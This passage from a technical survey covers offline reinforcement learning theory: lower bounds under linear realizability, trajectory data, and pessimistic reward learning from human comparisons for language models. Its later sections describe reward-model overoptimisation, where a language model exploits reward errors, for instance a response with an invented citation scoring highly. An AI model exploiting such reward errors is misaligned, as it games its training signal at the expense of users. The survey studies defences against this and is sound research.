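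| Linear optimal value | The optimal action values $Q_h^*$ |

A linear MDP satisfies all four conditions, and the last one follows from any of the others. Neither of the middle two, completeness and linearity of every policy's value, implies the other. Suppose every state in week 2 offers the same two treatments, worth 1 and 0.5, and each treatment's only feature is its worth. Week 1 has no rewards and a single constant feature. The backup of any $\max_a\phi(x,a)^\top\theta$ is then constant, so completeness holds. But if a policy gives the better treatment in only some week-2 states, its week-1 value depends on which states each week-1 action leads to, and a constant can't represent that. The next subsection gives an example of the reverse, where every policy's value is linear but completeness fails.

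Pessimistic value iteration, as Jin and colleagues define it, needs more than completeness, because subtracting a width makes the value function no longer the maximum of linear functions. The policy-level methods of Xie and colleagues and of Zanette and colleagues avoid this problem by evaluating each policy with a worst-case parameter, which keeps the action values linear. These methods need completeness only for the backups of policies.

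### Exponential lower bounds

With a single decision, a linear reward and data in every feature direction are enough to estimate the value of any policy. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) show in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that the analogous conditions are not enough with several steps. They assume all-policy linear realizability and the best possible feature coverage, with a smallest eigenvalue of $1/d$, but not completeness. Any algorithm then needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records to estimate a policy's value to within a constant.

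Let $m=d/2$. Each step of their hard problem has $m$ ordinary states and one special state. In an ordinary state, action 1 leads to the next special state and action 2 leads to the next ordinary state with the same number. A special state always leads to the next special state. Ordinary states pay nothing until the last step, where they pay $+1$ or $-1$ with mean $r_0$. Action 1 in ordinary state $i$ has the feature vector $e_i$, with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and action 2 has $e_{i+m}$. The special state has the features

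$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,(e_1+\dots+e_m)$$

for both actions. The log covers the ordinary states and both actions evenly but never contains a special state.

Suppose the next special state is worth $v$. Action 1 is then worth $v$ in every ordinary state, so a linear model assigns the current special state the value $\sqrt m\,v$. The rewards of the special states are set so that this is correct for the true values. But an error of $e$ in the estimate of $v$ becomes an error of $\sqrt m\,e$ in the linear prediction, and the next backup multiplies it by $\sqrt m$ again. After $H$ steps, the value of the first special state is $r_0\,m^{H/2}$. To distinguish a value of 0 from a value of 1, the learner must distinguish $r_0=0$ from $r_0=m^{-H/2}$, which takes on the order of $m^H$ records. With 20 features and ten steps, the learner must detect a mean of 0.00001 in rewards of $\pm1$, which takes about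 ten billion records or more.

The special state's features have length one and the data are equally dense in all directions, so its uncertainty width is the same as an ordinary state's and does not help detect the failure. The problem is not a linear MDP, because linear transition probabilities would require the special state to move to the next special state with probability $\sqrt m$, which exceeds 1.

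The result is about evaluating a given policy, but it also applies to choosing one. To show this, Wang and colleagues add a first decision between a sure reward of 0.5 and entering the hard problem, which is worth either 0 or 1. They also show that least squares works if, under the policy being evaluated, the states that follow the recorded ones have nearly the same feature covariance as the data. Their error bound contains the product of the covariance ratios at all steps, so a ratio of 2 at every step becomes a factor of 1,024 after ten steps.

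This particular problem becomes easy if rewards are noiseless, since a single record then reveals $r_0$, or if the log includes the special states. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) shows that neither change is enough in general. Its lower bounds apply to discounted problems without a fixed horizon in which the action values are still linear. They hold even when the learner observes exact rewards and transition probabilities and receives the best data distribution that anyone could choose in advance for the class of problems. A learner that can experiment needs exponentially less data on these problems.

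In Zanette's setting, some policies still reach states that are very rare in the data. Dylan Foster and colleagues rule this out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) by assuming concentrability, which means that the density ratio between any policy's state-action distribution and the data's never exceeds a constant. Even then, realizable values are not enough, because the number of records needed grows with the number of states, which can be arbitrarily large. This holds even in problems with only three steps. Concentrability limits how rare a reachable state can be in the data, but the data can still contain many states that policies hardly ever reach, and Foster and colleagues use such states to mislead the learner.

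### What whole trajectories make possible

Foster and colleagues' data consist of separate transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. A hospital usually has each patient's full history. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, prove that this difference matters. With complete trajectories, concentrability with constant $C$ and all-policy linear realizability, a number of trajectories of order

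$$\frac{C^4H^7d^4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough for a regret of at most $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors and whatever the number of states.

The proof depends on a state's range, the largest difference that the choice of action there can make to any policy's value. An MDP with all-policy linear realizability behaves like a linear MDP once we leave out the states with a small range. Leaving them out loses little value, because the choice of action hardly matters there. The learner skips these states by following the recorded actions and adding up the recorded rewards until it reaches a state where the choice matters, so the data must include the steps that followed each state.

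In Wang and colleagues' problem, both actions have the same features in a special state, so that state's range is zero. A complete trajectory that entered a special state would continue through the later special states and include their rewards, so the learner would not have to extrapolate.

Tkachuk and colleagues' learner is optimistic and relies on coverage of every policy, whereas a pessimistic learner would need coverage of only one good policy. It also matters that every policy's value is linear. Tkachuk and colleagues cite a result of Jia and colleagues that evaluating one policy can take exponentially many trajectories when only that policy's value is linear, even with concentrability. Their method has no known efficient implementation, and its sample size is more a proof of principle than a target, since the expression above comes to 50 billion with $C=2$, $H=5$, $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$.

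Zheng (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability*, gives a polynomial-time algorithm under essentially the same assumptions. The algorithm works backwards, fitting one regression per step on a fresh group of trajectories. It uses a further group to compute a confidence width $W(x)$ for each state $x$. The regression target for each trajectory sums the recorded rewards until the first later state $x$ where the fitted action values differ by at least $2W(x)$, then adds the highest fitted value there minus $W(x)$.

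This target is always the value of some real policy. Suppose the fitted values of two treatments are 0.9 and 0.3, and both are accurate to within 0.2. The target uses $0.9-0.2=0.7$. The first treatment is worth at least 0.7 and the second at most 0.5, so some random mixture of the two is worth exactly 0.7. If the true values are 0.8 and 0.4, the mixture gives the first treatment 75% of the time. The learner doesn't need to compute this mixture. Because the mixture exists, all-policy realizability makes the target's average linear, which ordinary value iteration cannot ensure.

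The returned policy is greedy with respect to the fitted values, and the penalty appears only inside the targets, so Zheng's method still requires coverage of every policy. Its formulas imply a sample size of order $CH^7d^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. This is smaller than Tkachuk and colleagues' bound by a factor of $C^3d^2$, although the constants are large. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ cannot be improved.

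Zheng also treats values that are only approximately linear. If every policy's action values are within $\eta$ of a linear function everywhere, and $\eta$ is known, a variant of the algorithm has a regret of at most

$$\frac{3\varepsilon}4+54\,H\sqrt{Cd}\;\eta .$$

Here $C$ only has to bound every policy's feature-covariance ratio, not its density ratio. The factor $\sqrt{Cd}$ amplifies error in the same way as ridge regression did for a single decision, and the horizon now multiplies it. With $H=5$, $C=2$ and $d=10$, the last term is about $1{,}200\,\eta$, which exceeds the largest possible regret of 5 unless the values are linear to within about 0.004.

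### When only the optimal value is linear

Even a learner that can experiment may need exponentially many samples under the weakest assumption in the table, that the optimal value is linear. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) proves this even when the best action is better than every other by a constant amount.

Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) show in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that completeness and coverage of the best policy do not make up for this in offline learning, even when the learner has just four candidate functions for the optimal values. In their hard problem, two first actions have average rewards of $1/2$ and $1/2+\Delta$. The better one leads, through a large group of intermediate states, to a final state where the logged action has reward 1. The other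 leads through a second large group to a final state where the logged action has reward 0. That state also has an action with reward 1 and a similar-looking one with reward $-2$, but neither appears in the log.

Under optimal play both final states are worth 1, so all four candidate functions give the two groups the same value. To find the right first action, the learner must either detect the difference $\Delta$, which takes about $1/\Delta^2$ records, or see the same intermediate state in two records, which takes about as many records as the square root of the number of states. Failing to detect a difference of $\Delta$ adds only $\Delta$ to the regret when there is a single decision, but here it can add more than 1, because a learner that takes the wrong first action has no safe way to collect the later reward. Even with complete trajectories, the number required can grow like $2^H$ in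 a longer version of the problem.

Liu and colleagues also find a flaw in a common form of pessimism for this setting, in which the learner picks the candidate function with the lowest optimal value and acts as if it were true. Suppose treatments $A$ and $B$ are worth 1 and 0 under one candidate, and 0.49 and 0.51 under the other. The second has the lower optimal value, so the learner gives $B$ and loses 1 if the first candidate is right. Giving $A$ would lose at most 0.02. Their algorithm compares each policy's loss across all plausible models and would avoid this mistake.

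Their positive results need coverage only of the best policy, but they add two kinds of condition. The first makes the decision robust to the remaining uncertainty. It can be a clear gap between the best action and the others, a curved set of available feature vectors, or a term in the objective that penalises departures from a reference policy. The second, such as Bellman completeness, makes the values estimable. With the penalty term and completeness, regret on the penalised objective falls like $\sqrt{C/n}$ for $n$ records, where $C$ is the density ratio of the best policy. Reaching regret $\varepsilon$ therefore takes a number of records of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^4$ in earlier work. The constants are again large. For a standard penalty with weight 0.1 and a horizon of five, the bound multiplies the estimation error by about 750,000.

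## Rewards learned from human judgements

The records discussed so far all contain a numerical reward. Records of conversations with a language model usually contain none, so developers ask people which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The developers fit a reward model to these judgements and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

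Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat learning from human judgements as a one-step problem. The prompt is the context $x$, the response is the action $a$, and the language model is the policy. The reward model is a pre-trained network whose last layer outputs a single number. If training adjusts only that layer, the reward is $\phi(x,a)^\top\theta^*$, where $\phi$ is the known output of the layers below. The optimizer's curse also occurs in this setting. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in which the true reward first rose and then fell as training pushed the learned reward higher.

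### Learning from comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model turns rewards into choice probabilities. A person who sees responses $a$ and $a'$ prefers $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a\succ a'\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,a'))}} .$$

The better response wins 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. *Pointwise or Pairwise* notes that adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. Comparisons therefore can't show whether the responses to a prompt are all good or all bad.

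Let $\psi_i$ be the features of the preferred response in comparison $i$ minus those of the rejected one. The maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+e^{-\psi_i^\top\theta}\big)$$

over vectors of length at most $S$. The data enter only through the differences $\psi_i$, so the design matrix becomes

$$\Lambda=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^n\psi_i\psi_i^\top .$$

A feature with the same value in both responses adds nothing to this matrix, however often it occurs. If every comparison is between two equally polite answers, the data contain no information about how politeness affects the reward.

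Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true parameter lies in the ellipsoid $\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_\Lambda\le\beta$ with

$$\beta=C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\nu^2}+\lambda S^2},\qquad \nu=\frac{1}{2+e^{2LS}+e^{-2LS}},$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant and $L$ is the length of the longest feature vector. (The published lemma has $LS$ in the exponents, but its proof uses $2LS$, because two rewards can differ by that much.) The factor $1/\nu$ appears because a comparison with a near-certain winner carries little information. With $L=1$, it is 9.5 for $S=1$ and 405 for $S=3$. The bound applies this worst case to every comparison, even though most pairs of responses may be much closer in quality.

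The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to cases where people rank several responses. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. The developers of InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, instead split each ranking into pairs and treated them as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues show that both methods converge to the true parameter and that using the full ranking is more efficient in large samples. In their simulations with four and nine responses per ranking, using the full ranking gave a smaller error, and the advantage was larger with nine.

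### A good fit and a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues also construct a linear problem with four responses in which the greedy policy has expected regret of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons $n$ above one. A pessimistic policy's regret falls as $1/\sqrt n$ on the same problem.

The earlier two-armed example has a counterpart with comparisons. Suppose $A$ has reward 1, $B$ and $C$ have reward 0, and the data contain many comparisons of $A$ with $C$ but only one of $A$ with $B$. There is a 27% chance that the person making that one comparison prefers $B$. The estimate then ranks $B$ above $A$ and the greedy policy has regret 1, so the expected regret stays near 0.27 however many comparisons of $A$ with $C$ are added.

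Zhu and colleagues simulated their own problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. The estimate's error, measured in the norm of the design matrix, shrank with more comparisons, but the greedy policy still performed poorly. The pessimistic policy used the same estimate, and its regret fell towards zero.

The pessimistic version is the policy-level rule with an ellipsoid, except that it subtracts a fixed reference vector $v$ from the features:

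$$\hat V(\pi)=\big(\bar\phi(\pi)-v\big)^\top\hat\theta-\beta\,\big\|\bar\phi(\pi)-v\big\|_{\Lambda^{-1}} .$$

The steps used to prove the central inequality then bound the regret by $2\beta\|\bar\phi(\pi^*)-v\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$. A matching lower bound shows that no learner can improve the dependence on $d$, $n$ and coverage by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The lower bound does not establish whether the factor $1/\nu$ is necessary.

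### What the reference vector does

Without a reference vector, the guarantee can be useless even with plentiful data. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Their difference is $(0,1)$, so comparing them gives no information about the first coordinate. With 99 comparisons and $\lambda=1$, the width of $(1,1)$ is 1.005, and more comparisons cannot bring it below 1. Subtracting $v=(1,0)$ removes the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the choice, and reduces the width to 0.10.

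Subtracting a constant vector $v$ from the features can change the pessimistic policy, because the penalty is not linear in the features. Zhu and colleagues remark that the subtraction does not change the resulting policy, which is true of the greedy policy but not always of the pessimistic one. If $v$ is the feature vector of one response, that response has an index of zero. Another response replaces it only if the lower bound on its advantage is positive, so the reference response is the default in doubtful cases. For example, suppose the estimated reward of $B$ is 0.2 higher than that of $A$ and the penalty on their difference is 0.3. The rule then chooses whichever of the two is the reference.

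Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. Another option is the average feature vector of the language model before it is trained on the reward. With this choice, the original model has an index of zero, so the policy with the highest index is at least as good as the original model whenever the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$.

### Penalising distance from a reference model

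A language model can produce far too many responses for anyone to search over all policies this way. Developers usually train the model to maximise the learned reward minus a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With the true reward, the objective is

$$J_\eta(\pi)=V(\pi)-\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\left[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right],$$

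where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. The best policy for this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{\eta r(x,a)}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a justification for a KL penalty, because the penalty keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover. But the penalty depends on how probable a response is under the reference model, not on how well the data determine its reward.

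Suppose the reference model gives response $A$ with probability 0.99 and $B$ with probability 0.01, and their estimated rewards are 0.5 and 1. With $\eta=5$, the KL penalty keeps the trained model's probability of giving $B$ down to 11%. This helps if $B$'s estimate comes from one lucky judgement and $B$ is really worth 0. But if thousands of judgements show that $B$ really is worth 1, the model loses about 0.45 in expected reward compared with always giving $B$, even though the estimate is reliable. More data would not reduce this loss, whereas an uncertainty penalty would shrink as judgements accumulated. With $\eta=20$, the model gives $B$ more than 99% of the time in both cases, so the KL penalty no longer protects against the lucky judgement.

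*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) combines the two penalties. Its algorithm fits a reward model, subtracts an uncertainty penalty $\Gamma(x,a)$ to get $q(x,a)$, and returns the policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{\eta q(x,a)}$. In the linear case, $\Gamma$ is a multiple of the width. The main analysis assumes numerical rewards, a correct model class and data collected by the reference model. The paper also extends the results to pairwise comparisons.

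The algorithm needs a number of records of order $1/\varepsilon$ to bring the regret down to $\varepsilon$, with coverage of only one policy. This regret is measured on $J_\eta$, relative to the policy $\pi^*_\eta$ that maximises $J_\eta$. If $0\le r-q\le2\Gamma$, then

$$J_\eta(\pi_\eta^*)-J_\eta(\hat\pi)\le\eta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\eta^*}\big[(r-q)^2\big]\le4\eta\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*_\eta}\big[\Gamma^2\big] .$$

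The central inequality contains $\Gamma$, which falls like $1/\sqrt N$, but this bound contains $\Gamma^2$, which falls like $1/N$. The square appears because the policy's probabilities change gradually with the estimated rewards and the objective is flat near its maximum, so small errors reduce the objective very little.

Without pessimism, the squared error would be averaged over an unknown policy between $\pi_\eta^*$ and $\hat\pi$, so earlier work needed coverage of all policies. When the pessimistic reward estimate never exceeds the true reward, moving from $\pi_\eta^*$ towards $\hat\pi$ takes probability away from the most underestimated responses. The average squared error is therefore largest at $\pi_\eta^*$, so coverage of that policy is enough.

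The faster rate does not carry over to the reward alone. Comparing $\hat\pi$ with a policy that always gives a response of reference probability $p$, the definition of $J_\eta$ implies a loss in reward of at most

$$\varepsilon+\frac{\log(1/p)}{\eta} .$$

The second term is as small as $\varepsilon$ only if $\eta$ is of order $1/\varepsilon$. The required number of records is proportional to $\eta/\varepsilon$, so it is again of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, the usual rate for unregularised regret.

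For some other divergences, such as the chi-squared divergence, the paper proves a rate of $1/\varepsilon$ with no uncertainty penalty and no coverage condition. The chi-squared penalty is so strong that both the best and the learned policy stay close to the reference model. In simulated linear problems, regret under a KL penalty depended on how well the behaviour policy covered the good actions, but under a chi-squared penalty coverage made almost no difference in large samples. Regret is again measured on the regularised objective, so the result doesn't imply that the learner can find an uncovered response with a high reward.

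### Choosing among sampled responses

Developers can also leave the language model unchanged, sample $N$ responses to a prompt and return the one with the highest predicted reward. This method, best-of-$N$, is the greedy rule applied to a random menu, and a longer menu increases the risk of the optimizer's curse, selecting a response because its reward is overestimated. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, add an uncertainty penalty. They train a small network on typical responses from the language model to predict the reward model's internal features. When selecting a response, they subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from each predicted reward, assuming that the features of unusual responses are harder to predict.

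Their theorem covers a linear version in which responses are normally distributed feature vectors and the true reward depends only on the part of the vector inside some subspace. The learned reward is correct inside the subspace but also depends on directions outside it, which its training data did not cover. The prediction network trains only on vectors inside the subspace, so its error measures how far a response lies outside. The theorem uses the unsquared error as the penalty, and its proof requires the parts of a response inside and outside the subspace to be independent. If the penalty is scaled to the size of the reward model's mistake, the method loses a share of the best available reward that goes to zero as $N$ grows. Plain best-of-$N$ keeps losing a fixed share, which is 29% if the spurious part of the score varies as much as the true part.

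This theorem does not explain the decline in true reward seen in practice with plain best-of-$N$, because in the linear model that reward still rises with $N$. The bound can also be uninformative until $N$ is extremely large. Suppose every direction has variance one, the true and spurious parts of the score vary equally, and ten directions lie outside the subspace. Even with a perfect measure of distance, the bound then guarantees an improvement over plain best-of-$N$ only when $N$ reaches about $10^{25}$.

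In their experiments, Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 responses per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and counted a response as good if its final answer was correct. They trained the prediction network on responses to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and tested it on new GSM8K problems and two harder collections. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each method's best $N$ and at $N=512$.

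| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative and compares the penalised method at its best $N$ with the reward model at $N=512$. With both at $N=512$, the gain is 9.6 percentage points, and with each at its best $N$, it is 3.3 points.

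On the other two collections, ignoring the reward model worked best. This suggests that the penalty works partly by selecting typical responses, regardless of how uncertain the reward model is. In one of the paper's examples, the response with the highest reward was wrong and left out the required answer format, while the response chosen with the penalty was correct and followed the format. Some of the gain may therefore come from filtering out badly formatted answers.

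The penalty also differs from $w(x,a)$ in that it depends on which responses the prediction network was trained on, not on how many human judgements the reward model learned from, so collecting more judgements would not in itself reduce it. The larger networks had about half the prediction error of the small ones, but using them led to slightly fewer correct answers being selected. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks also predicting unusual responses well. Predicting the features of a random network instead of the reward model's own features worked much worse, with at most 74.9% correct at $N=512$.

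### Spending a small number of labels

If judgements are expensive, a learner may be able to choose which records people should label. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) studies this for multi-step problems. The log contains states and actions but no rewards, and each label is a numerical reward, not a comparison. The learner fits a ridge regression to the labelled records, then sets the reward of every record in the log to its pessimistic index, or to zero if the index is negative. The widths in the index are computed from the labelled records only. The learner then runs a pessimistic method on the completed log. Because earlier labels influence which record is labelled next, $\beta$ comes from the self-normalised bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues.

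In a linear MDP, the regret is at most

$$\Gamma_{\text{off}}+2\beta H\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[w(x,a)^2\big]} ,$$

where $H$ is the effective horizon. The first term depends only on the recorded states and actions, so labels cannot reduce it. The second shows where labels are most useful: they should reduce the width along the best policy's path.

The paper gives an exact formula for how much one more label reduces the average squared width. In the three-action example, suppose $C$ is the best action, with a squared width of 0.164. As before, a label for $B$ is more informative about $C$ than a label for $C$ itself. One more label for $B$ reduces the squared width to 0.132, while one for $C$ reduces it to 0.141 and one for $A$ makes almost no difference.

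Because the best policy is unknown in practice, the method, called SURE, uses the current policy's value estimates to identify promising states. It then labels uncertain records from which those states can be reached. The regret bound holds for any choice of records to label, but it does not show that these estimates are a good substitute for knowing the best policy's path. In experiments with several domains and learning algorithms, SURE performed nearly as well as a learner with all the rewards while using few labels.

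### When the features are learned too

The analysis for comparisons treats the features $\phi$ as fixed, but developers often train the whole reward model, including the layers that produce them. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, replacing the features with the gradient of the reward with respect to its parameters. The new bound contains a term that grows with the reward's curvature and does not shrink as comparisons accumulate. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could remove this term, and how to construct a valid confidence set when the features change slowly during training.

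A width computed from the final features can be small even when a response differs from the training data in a way that affects its reward. Suppose none of the compared responses contained an invented citation. Training then does nothing to make the network represent the difference between real and invented citations, so a response with an invented one may have almost the same features as a good response. In that case its width is small and its predicted reward is high, as in the earlier example where $C$ was worth 0.20 and a linear model fitted $A$ and $B$ perfectly.

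Training several reward models and penalising disagreement between them can reveal such errors if the models happen to learn different features, but not if they all make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited by Yu and colleagues, found that such ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models' errors but do not eliminate it.
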